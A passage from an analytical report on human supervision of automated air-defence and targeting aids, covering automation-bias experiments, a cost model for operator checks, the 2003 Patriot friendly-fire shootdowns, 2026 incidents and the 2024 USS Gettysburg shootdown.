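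The Israeli results also seem to conflict with early press reports that operators spent only seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, an aid that Israel used to find suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about this, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision before any operator saw a name, much as Aegis crews make part of their decision when they set doctrine.

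### What explanations change

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation might help them recognise when it is wrong. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, which reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory with 60 people each, recruited through a university. Participants guided a simulated three-vehicle convoy through a town while watching for threats and answering a commander's questions. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Some of the commander's messages gave participants the information they needed to overrule the agent.

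In each experiment, one group saw only the agent's suggestions. A second group also saw the agent's reasons, and a third group saw the suggestions, the reasons and how many hours old the agent's information was. In the first experiment, the map showed possible dangers only on the current route. In the second, it also showed them on the route the agent suggested.

| Dangers shown on the map | What the agent gave | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Sound advice rejected, out of 12 | Average decision time |
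|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | Suggestion | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 s |
| Current route only | Suggestion and reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 s |
| Current route only | Suggestion, reasons and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 s |
| Both routes | Suggestion | 1.00 | 3.75 | 10.9 s |
| Both routes | Suggestion and reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 12.5 s |
| Both routes | Suggestion, reasons and age of information | 1.50 | 3.10 | 12.5 s |

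In the first experiment, people accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave reasons, and they were no slower. Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think the added information created ambiguity, and that people responded by going along with the agent. A participant who learned that a report was four hours old still had to decide whether that made it too old to use. An operations room could have the same problem if a display showed the age of a track's last update but not whether the update was too old to use.

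Participants varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, six of the 20 participants who saw no reasons accepted all six wrong suggestions, and two accepted none. A ship's safety may therefore depend a good deal on who is on watch.

With dangers on both routes visible, people accepted few wrong suggestions whether or not they saw the agent's reasons. But they also rejected three to four times as many sound ones. They made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with about 15 in the first experiment, and took several seconds longer on each. The extra information made people more willing to overrule the agent but no better at judging when they should.

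Patton and colleagues also showed half of their participants a sentence explaining the aid's choice, for example that a certain ship had shadowed theirs on 13 of the previous 15 moves. These participants said they trusted the aid more, but they were no more accurate overall. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for participants who saw no explanation, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

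A difference between the two tasks may explain why reasons helped people with the convoy but not with the ships. In the convoy task, the commander's messages could contradict the agent's reasons, so a person who read both had grounds for doubt. In the ship task, the explanation summarised the same movements that had led the algorithm to its choice. If an innocent ship happened to move in step with the participant's, the explanation would accurately report this and make the wrong choice look better supported.

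This suggests that explanations on a warship are most useful when someone in the operations room has information that the computer lacks. For example, the explanation "hostile because it does not answer IFF" would help an officer who has just heard that a friendly helicopter's transponder has failed. But the crew of Vincennes would have been reassured by "hostile because it sent a military IFF code", because it repeats the false reply that misled them.

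Explanations also changed behaviour in Israel. When Shereshevsky and colleagues gave participants more detail about the basis for each recommendation, participants no longer treated human and computer advice differently. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led people to evaluate the aid's recommendations more thoughtfully. If the difference disappeared because participants approved more of the strikes the aid recommended, this was an improvement only to the extent that those strikes were sound.

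People's trust ratings were a poor guide to how well they used the advice. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, the group that caught the most errors gave the agent the lowest trust ratings. In Patton and colleagues' study, explanations raised trust but not accuracy. A survey showing that sailors like and trust a planner would therefore be weak evidence of how well they check it.

### Errors caught and good plans blocked

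Even a careful operator can do more harm than good if nearly all of the computer's plans are sound. Consider a hypothetical planner that produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who catches 60% of the wrong plans and refuses 4% of the sound ones would stop 30 wrong plans but also reject 38 sound ones.

| | Wrong plans | Sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the planner | 50 | 950 |
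| Refused by the operator | 30 | 38 |
| Approved by the operator | 20 | 912 |

The operator stops 30 wrong plans and blocks 38 good ones. More than half of the refusals are mistakes because good plans outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, and even a small error rate on the good plans produces many wrong refusals. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the ship would be better off without the check, with 50 bad outcomes instead of 58.

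Mistakes rarely cost the same, and checking also takes time. Let W be the cost of carrying out a wrong plan and B the cost of losing a sound one. Let d be the share of approved sound plans that fail because the check delayed them. The check is worthwhile if:

30 × W > (38 + 912 × d) × B

The left side is the harm the operator prevents, and the right side is the harm from good plans that the operator blocks or delays too long.

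| Approved sound plans that come too late | Sound plans lost | How many times as costly a wrong plan must be for the check to help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 56 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 129 | 4.3 |
| All | 950 | 31.7 |

A one-minute check may delay nothing important when bombers are 20 minutes away, and the operator helps as long as a wrong plan is at least slightly worse than a blocked one. When a missile leaves 1.7 seconds for a decision, almost any check makes almost every plan late, so checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong plan were about 32 times as bad as a lost one.

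The harm done by accepting or refusing a plan depends on the mistake in it. If the plan uses two missiles where one would do, carrying it out may do much less harm than refusing it and letting the attacker through. If it targets an airliner, W includes the deaths of everyone on board. The harm B is smaller if the operator can get another plan in a few seconds, because refusing then causes only a short delay. It therefore makes sense for operators to spend their time identifying the target and leave most questions of timing and missile numbers to the computer.

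Wright and colleagues' results give a sense of how real people might do on the same 1,000 plans. In the experiment with one visible route, participants who saw the agent's reasons caught 81% of its wrong suggestions and rejected 9% of its sound ones. At those rates, an operator would stop about 40 errors and block 87 good plans. In the experiment with both routes visible, participants who saw the reasons caught 85% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 32% of the sound ones. At those rates, an operator would stop only two more errors but block 301 good plans.

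These figures are rough because the agent in the convoy task was wrong a third of the time, which gave its users good reason to be suspicious. People using a planner that was wrong only once in 20 plans would probably reject fewer of its plans, whether sound or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

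Improving the planner also makes the check harder to justify. If only 10 of the 1,000 plans are wrong, the same operator stops 6 errors and blocks about 40 good plans. Even if delay does no harm, the check then helps only if a wrong plan does nearly seven times as much harm as blocking a good one, up from 1.3 times. If the operator becomes more trusting and catches only 40% of the errors, the figure rises to about ten times.

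### Confidence displays

Operators would block fewer good plans if they knew which plans to examine. Suppose the planner marks 200 of its 1,000 plans as low-confidence, and 40 of the 50 wrong plans are among them. One in five of the marked plans is wrong, compared with one in 80 of the rest. An operator who checks only the marked plans, with the same skill as before, stops 24 errors and blocks about 6 good plans. Compared with checking every plan, the operator stops 6 fewer errors but blocks 32 fewer good plans, and the other 800 plans go ahead without delay.

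All of this depends on the computer's confidence being low when its plans are likely to be wrong. A planner might reasonably assign low confidence to a track with a weak radar echo, but high confidence to a track with a clear echo and a false IFF reply, because nothing in that track's data looks unusual. An operator who has learned not to check high-confidence plans would then miss the error.

In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the advisers described as well tested and 4.6% with the others. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate with both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

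Kahn and colleagues set the accuracy of the advice independently of the label, so the "well-tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. They see the cadets' response to the labels as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible if the labels were accurate, but in this experiment they were not. A label on a warship could affect its crew in the same way, so a navy would need to test the confidence figures as carefully as the plans.

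A Canadian team is preparing a more direct test. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Cognitive Shadow, which learns how experts make decisions and recommends what they would probably do. An added model learns where those recommendations tend to be wrong, to estimate how reliable each new one is. The team plans to show people the recommendations in one phase and add the reliability estimates in the next.

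The results so far come from 35 people, mostly university students, who did the task without any aid. In each 12-minute scenario, they classified 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting how many of each vessel's seven features looked suspicious, such as an automatic identification signal that was off. Up to two suspicious features meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The features changed twice during each scenario, so participants had to keep rechecking vessels they had already classified.

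In the three main scenarios, participants classified between 77% and 85% of the vessels correctly. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 93% of the time, but they recognised only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels and usually marked the rest as uncertain. The researchers left out four people with unusually low scores, which slightly raised these figures.

This baseline shows which mistakes people make before a computer influences them. People who tend to underrate certain threats may not notice when an aid rates the same threats too low. The team also intends to train Cognitive Shadow on the baseline data, so the program could learn this tendency from its users. Low confidence figures for the underrated vessels would then be especially valuable, and the later phases can test whether the program produces them.

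### From the laboratory to the operations room

The experiments that counted how often people followed wrong advice differ from air defence in several ways.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 120 people recruited through a university | 33% | No limit once the participant opened the suggestion |
| Patton and colleagues | 126 people recruited online | 13% | Set by the participant |
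| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | About 50% | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer |

The most obvious weakness is the participants, but it is hard to say which way they bias the results. Experienced officers know more about aircraft and missiles than students do, which should help them notice a bad plan, but they may also have watched a system work correctly for years and so be less suspicious of it. The cadets' results suggest that military people can resist wrong advice better than civilians, but the cadets were future army officers in an introductory international relations course, and none of them had to check a ship's engagement plan.

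The high rate of wrong recommendations in these experiments probably makes people look better at catching mistakes than they would be at sea. Someone who sees a wrong recommendation every few minutes expects another one. An officer might go through an entire deployment without seeing the planner make a serious mistake, and then have to recognise one during an attack.

Participants in two of the three studies also had plenty of time. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, the simulation paused while people decided, and their average of 8 to 13 seconds per decision would take up much of the time available against many missiles. Kahn and colleagues did limit the time, but participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them resist it. Similarly, officers and the computer classify tracks separately in the Dutch system, but an operator with an automated planner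 usually sees the computer's plan first.

The decisions were also simpler. A participant could check an aircraft's wings against a guide, while an engagement plan may contain a dozen pairings that make sense only together and depend on numbers the operator cannot verify. None of the three experiments tested whether people notice something the computer has left out. This matters in air defence because a good plan for five missiles may not show that there is a sixth.

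Every participant in these experiments decided alone, so the results can't show whether a team would catch more mistakes or fewer. In an operations room, a colleague may notice a mistake and speak up, as an officer on Vincennes did when he said that the aircraft might be an airliner. But one person's false report can also convince everyone else.

Survey questions are even further from combat. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project behind *Black Box Warfare*, describes its method as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. The participants were real military personnel, and the replica showed them roughly what a real operator would see. But they knew that nobody would die, and they may have answered as they thought a responsible soldier should. Laboratory participants can instead care too little,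 as when Wright and colleagues had to dismiss five people for falling asleep.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. Students caught 81% of wrong plans in a convoy task, but a warship's crew may not. The comparisons within each experiment are more likely to carry over, because the researchers changed one feature of the aid and kept the participants, task and pressure the same. Even these comparisons need testing in the setting where a navy will use the aid.

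A navy could run that test during ordinary training by inserting a few wrong plans into simulator exercises with complete crews. The wrong plans would have to be rare so that crews didn't expect them, so the test would take many exercises. If a crew caught 12 out of 20 wrong plans, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The navy would also have to count the sound plans that the crew refused and time each decision. Without such tests, much of the evidence on trained crews supervising real weapons comes from accidents, including those with the Patriot missile system in 2003.

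## Patriot in 2003: supervising a system that can fire by itself

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system the US Army has used since the early 1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar, believing it was Iraqi. Patriot crews supervise a computer much as an Aegis crew does, and the inquiries that followed explain in some detail what one of those crews knew when it fired.

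### Semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. The three soldiers in the station are an officer, an assistant and a communications operator, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). Only the officer and the assistant work directly with the air-defence computer. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries and has limited remote control over them.

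The computer tracks the objects that the radar detects and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It bases the classification on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an IFF query. The crew see the classification as a symbol on a screen. The mode determines what happens next.

| | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
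| What starts a launch | A soldier's order | The computer |
| If the crew do nothing | The battery holds fire | The battery fires |
| How the crew stop a launch | They withhold the order | They override the computer in time |

The crew therefore approves launches in semi-automatic mode and can veto them in automatic mode. Identification has a separate setting, either automatic or manual, so a crew can keep the decision to launch while the computer identifies the target.

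Hawley and colleagues describe the switch from semi-automatic to automatic as "trading" control, a term they take from Sheridan. The operator hands the computer a whole set of tasks and can take them back later. In sharing control, by contrast, the human and the computer do different parts of the job at the same time. The important decision in trading control is when to switch, and a crew may have to make it before they know what is coming. They also have to remember which mode the system is in, because Patriot shows different information in different modes, and an operator who changes a setting and forgets to switch back may misread the screen.

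### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, appeared and seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

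The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types in use around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base happened to fit it. The RAF board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Several other things might have exposed the mistake, but none did.

| Possible check | Why it failed |
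|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted IFF, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
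| The aircraft's route | The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Waiting | The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

Loading the unencrypted codes might not have saved the aircraft. If the power failure disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the aircraft could not have answered either kind of query. Waiting probably would have saved the aircraft, because the board expected the computer to reclassify the track as the flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have risked the crew's radar and possibly their lives.

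The Patriot crew had a minute, longer than the 46 seconds left to the frigate's operator in the earlier time budget. They could have used it to ask someone else about the track, but they had no good link to anyone with a better picture. Extra time helps a supervisor only if they can use it to check something. A human approved this launch, but nearly everything that person knew about the target came from the computer.

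US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The RAF board agreed that the transponder had failed but considered it one of several causes, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The board's explanation is more useful to anyone designing a human check, because transponders break and one reason to have a person approve the launch is to avoid firing on a friendly aircraft that does not reply.

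### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, a Central Command spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system, so the established misidentification in this case was made by people in the air.

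StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an unofficial account, claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system in automatic mode. If so, the battery was in a veto mode with nobody at the console to stop it from firing. Neither the spokesman's statement nor the Defense Science Board's public summary confirms this.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier. Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. The F/A-18 had looked like a ballistic missile, whereas the Tornado had resembled an anti-radiation one. Soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary of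 the investigation did not list the procedures.

Agreement between three posts is strong confirmation only if each judged the track independently. On Vincennes, the three people who carried out the launch had all relied on the same false identification. The public findings on the F/A-18 do not show how much the three posts relied on shared data.

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Aircraft taken for an anti-radiation missile | Patriot taken for an enemy missile system | Aircraft taken for a ballistic missile |
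| Time to decide | About a minute | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |
| Action | Patriot crew fired in self-defence | Patriot radar locked on, and the pilot fired at it | Patriot fired after three posts misidentified the aircraft |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### The jobs left over for the crew

Hawley and colleagues did their research in 2004, while the Army was still working out what had gone wrong. They trace many of the difficulties of supervising a machine to the way designers divide the work. Designers often automate whatever a computer can do and leave people the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate, whether or not those tasks together make a sensible job.

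Designers usually check whether the tasks left to the operator are too much for one person. They are less likely to notice that the tasks do not fit together, which Hawley and colleagues consider a subtler and more dangerous problem. A Patriot operator might spend hours watching a quiet screen, adjust a few settings and report a fault. These tasks do little to prepare the operator to decide, within a minute, whether the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile.

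The operator needs a mental model, an idea of what the system is doing and how a change in its inputs will affect its outputs. People build and maintain this model by taking part in the work. An operator who has identified aircraft all morning knows which routes they use and where they usually start to descend, while someone who has watched the computer do it may know only that it has raised no alarm. Bainbridge described this loss of situation awareness in process plants.

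Skill decay takes longer. Hawley and colleagues compare air-defence crews with pilots who become worse at flying by hand because they rely heavily on automatic flight controls. The usual remedy is regular practice in a simulator, but a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Teams can also lose skills, because automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to each other, and they may then coordinate poorly in an unusual event.

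Too much trust in a system leads to automation bias, but trust recovers slowly after a failure, and people may meanwhile ignore sound advice. Hawley and colleagues therefore support teaching operators how reliable the system is, why it fails and in which situations. A Patriot crew in 2003 could have been taught that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile is so broad that a friendly aircraft descending without working IFF may fit it.

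### Drills and judgement

The Army's boards of inquiry criticised Patriot training for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues say that much of it had come to teach soldiers to respond to a cue with a set action, with little thought. Soldiers learned facts about air defence in a classroom and then practised using the controls in a simulator. They got much less practice at using what they knew to decide what to do.

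This kind of training suits jobs such as setting up a launcher, where the right steps seldom change, but it prepares people poorly for checking a computer. If the computer applies the rule "this flight path and no IFF reply means an anti-radiation missile", a soldier who has memorised the same rule will reach the same answer, only more slowly. To check the computer usefully, the soldier needs knowledge that the rule leaves out, such as where friendly aircraft usually descend or which missiles the enemy has. The RAF board found a similar gap. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to false alarms.

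Hawley and colleagues conclude that effective supervision needs a skilled operator in "somewhat continuous and meaningful interaction with the system". They acknowledge that this seems to defeat the purpose of automation, which is often to free the operator from continuous involvement. The Dutch CONSENT setting is one way to keep the officer involved, since the officer keeps identifying tracks and the computer flags disagreements. However, the officer then does work that the computer could have done, and may not have time for it during a large attack.

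Skilled operators can partly make up for being less involved. Experts in similar jobs can follow a situation with less effort than novices and get back into it faster after an interruption. Training experts takes realistic scenarios, a detailed review after each exercise, and time. Time may be the hardest to provide in an army that moves soldiers to new jobs every few years.

Only some of the evidence for this advice comes from Patriot. The boards criticised Patriot training after investigating real shootdowns, and Hawley and colleagues had watched Patriot training themselves. Much of the rest comes from aviation, factories and nuclear plants. Hawley and colleagues did not compare Patriot crews who had different kinds of training, so their work cannot show how many wrong engagements better training would prevent.

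### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. Hawley and colleagues say that crews fought them in automatic mode, watching while the computer carried out the engagements.

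They say the same of the 1991 Gulf War, but that record is much less certain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over whether the Army's own studies had overstated Patriot's success. The 2003 results are better established because several other sensors observed most of the interceptions. The Iraqi missiles were also easier targets in some ways, since they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the 1991 missiles had.

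A rough calculation shows why automatic mode is attractive against ballistic missiles. If air resistance is ignored, a missile fired 150 km at an angle of 45 degrees lands after about 175 seconds. Suppose the defenders have to hit it at a height of 15 km, which it passes on the way down at 155 seconds. If the radar detects it 60 seconds after launch, tracking takes 15 seconds and the interceptor flies for 20, the crew have 60 seconds to decide. If six missiles arrive together, the crew have 10 seconds for each. With these invented but plausible figures, a crew could probably approve one engagement by hand but would struggle with a large salvo.

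But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, or more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms under those conditions. The figures in the table are for a computer that recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a small share of the sorties for missiles.

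| Friendly sorties that look like missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have made fewer than 1 in 200 alarms false. A crew facing that attack would have good reason to trust the computer and fire quickly. The Defense Science Board similarly describes Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software, and says this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. It recommends giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

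Limiting automatic mode to ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else would not reliably have protected the F/A-18, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. Any rule based on target type can fail when the system misclassifies the target. Rules based on location might do better. The Defense Science Board suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and a crew could refuse to fire automatically into them.

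Several causes of the 2003 shootdowns had little to do with the operators at the console. The Defense Science Board says that encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that US air-defence systems could not reliably share or match tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that earlier decisions about software by procurement officials and contractors were central to how the software contributed to the shootdowns, although human error also played a part.

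These explanations fit the Tornado case well. The RAF board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch, and better training cannot fix a broken transponder. But Patriot's crews were not an independent check on its software, because poor communications left them dependent on the computer's classification and their training gave them little reason to doubt it.

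### What changed for Patriot crews

Hawley and Mares (2007) defined supervisory control of Patriot as effective when soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado formally met that standard, which suggests that it is too weak unless soldiers can also judge the target for themselves. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. *Meaning-less Human Control* similarly argues that human control over air-defence systems has become nominal.

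The Army did make crews more aware of the danger. In an Army-sponsored study, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine important information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
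| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Concentrating on one thing and missing others | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

Automation bias came second from last, although it is close to what the inquiries had described. Most of the soldiers said their training stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's advice to fire. That may be true, but the interviews did not test whether these soldiers would catch a wrong classification. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about automation bias more than the others. They may have understood the system's limits better, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

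Soldiers also gave track identification a fairly low score, partly because several people share the task. Sharing it may not prevent errors, though, since operators at three posts had made the same mistake about the F/A-18.

Some of the old training problems remained. Instructors still taught and tested system operation mainly as a series of procedures. Soldiers might know which settings to change when ordered, but not how the change would affect the system. They said they learned much of this by themselves, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. The 15 operators in the study averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers.

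Crews also had little practice at staying alert, because training seldom included long periods of monitoring. On deployment they might operate the system for 12 to 24 hours at a time. The more experienced soldiers recognised that a tired crew tends to rely more on the computer. Doing well in a short, busy exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a crew would respond to one odd track near the end of a quiet night.

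Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system does what it does, including its limits and the indirect effects of each setting. They also wanted evaluators to score operators' supervisory skills as well as the outcome of an exercise. If the computer is right throughout an exercise, a crew that accepts everything it proposes will destroy every missile and hit no friendly aircraft, and will get the same outcome score as a crew that checks each track. The difference between the two crews will appear only when the computer is wrong.

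### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, air-defence crews have again had to operate with friendly aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles in the same airspace. Some of the incidents have little bearing on ground-based systems. For example, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived.

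A Patriot was involved in an incident in Bahrain on 9 March that injured 32 civilians. The US military first said that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area. Bahrain's government later said that a Patriot had intercepted the drone overhead, saving lives, according to Reuters' *Bahrain cites air defense role in March 9 Iranian drone incident* (2026). On that account, the system engaged a real threat, and the harm raises the separate question of where to intercept a drone even when it has been correctly identified.

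The most serious case is the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It does not specify whether the weapons were fired from the ground or the air. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Central Command declined to comment while the investigation continued. If a fighter pilot fired, the case would provide little evidence about crews who supervise an automated battery.

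## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a wrong decision on a degraded picture

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18F fighters coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target just after the two crew members ejected. The second passed about 30 metres from the other jet. The cruiser's crew thought both aircraft were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group whose positions the carrier's aircraft had attacked the previous evening.

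Gettysburg uses Aegis, as Vincennes did, but with much newer equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the first ship of its class to go through a modernisation programme that upgraded its air defences. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* says it was the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the same deployment. The public record therefore has more detail on what people did than on what the computers showed them.

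### A cruiser outside the plan

Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, and his team were responsible for defending the whole carrier group against missiles. A different commander, aboard the carrier, controlled the defending fighters. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer who analysed the investigation in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, considers this split an important weakness because the cruiser could fire safely only if the two teams coordinated closely.

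The teams had little practice at this. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

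Gettysburg's team took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. Shukla reports that they had only a couple of printed briefing slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets over to each other. Investigators found that the operations-room team did not understand how the aircraft would return.

The Houthis then responded sooner than the group expected, and the carrier's staff reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise his concerns, Air Force Times reports.

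### From detection to launch

The times below are in GMT, three hours behind local time. They come mainly from Shukla's chronology, and the events after the launches come from Air Force Times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses its main data link for almost three hours |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft launch |
| 18:21 | A radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
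| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons, and the radar aircraft tracks eight more threats |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands, but defensive fighters, tankers and the radar aircraft stay up |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging, and fires |
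| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second track |
| 23:25 | The carrier group's legal officer notices friendly markings on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Almost 23:30 | The group's staff have still not ordered a ceasefire |

Air Force Times puts both launches about a minute later, between 23:25 and 23:26. By either account, the crew fired only a minute or two after detecting the tracks.

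The first jet was a tanker returning from refuelling other fighters. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. The second jet was 5 nautical miles behind, about a minute at that speed. Its crew saw the explosion, accelerated and prepared to eject, but the second missile's motor burned out five seconds before it passed them. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

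The group had reason to expect more missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that other drones were reportedly still in the air. But Business Insider describes some confusion over whether the attack had ended. The last missile engagement in Shukla's chronology came more than two hours before the cruiser fired at the jets.

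### What the combat system showed

Both jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship had several ways to recognise them, and most were working badly.

One was encrypted IFF, which by Shukla's count failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before the shootdown and five times in the last five hours. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not report those last five failures to the group's commanders, whose standing orders required fully working IFF. When IFF failed, the display could show an old reply, show no reply, or fail to attach a reply to the right track.

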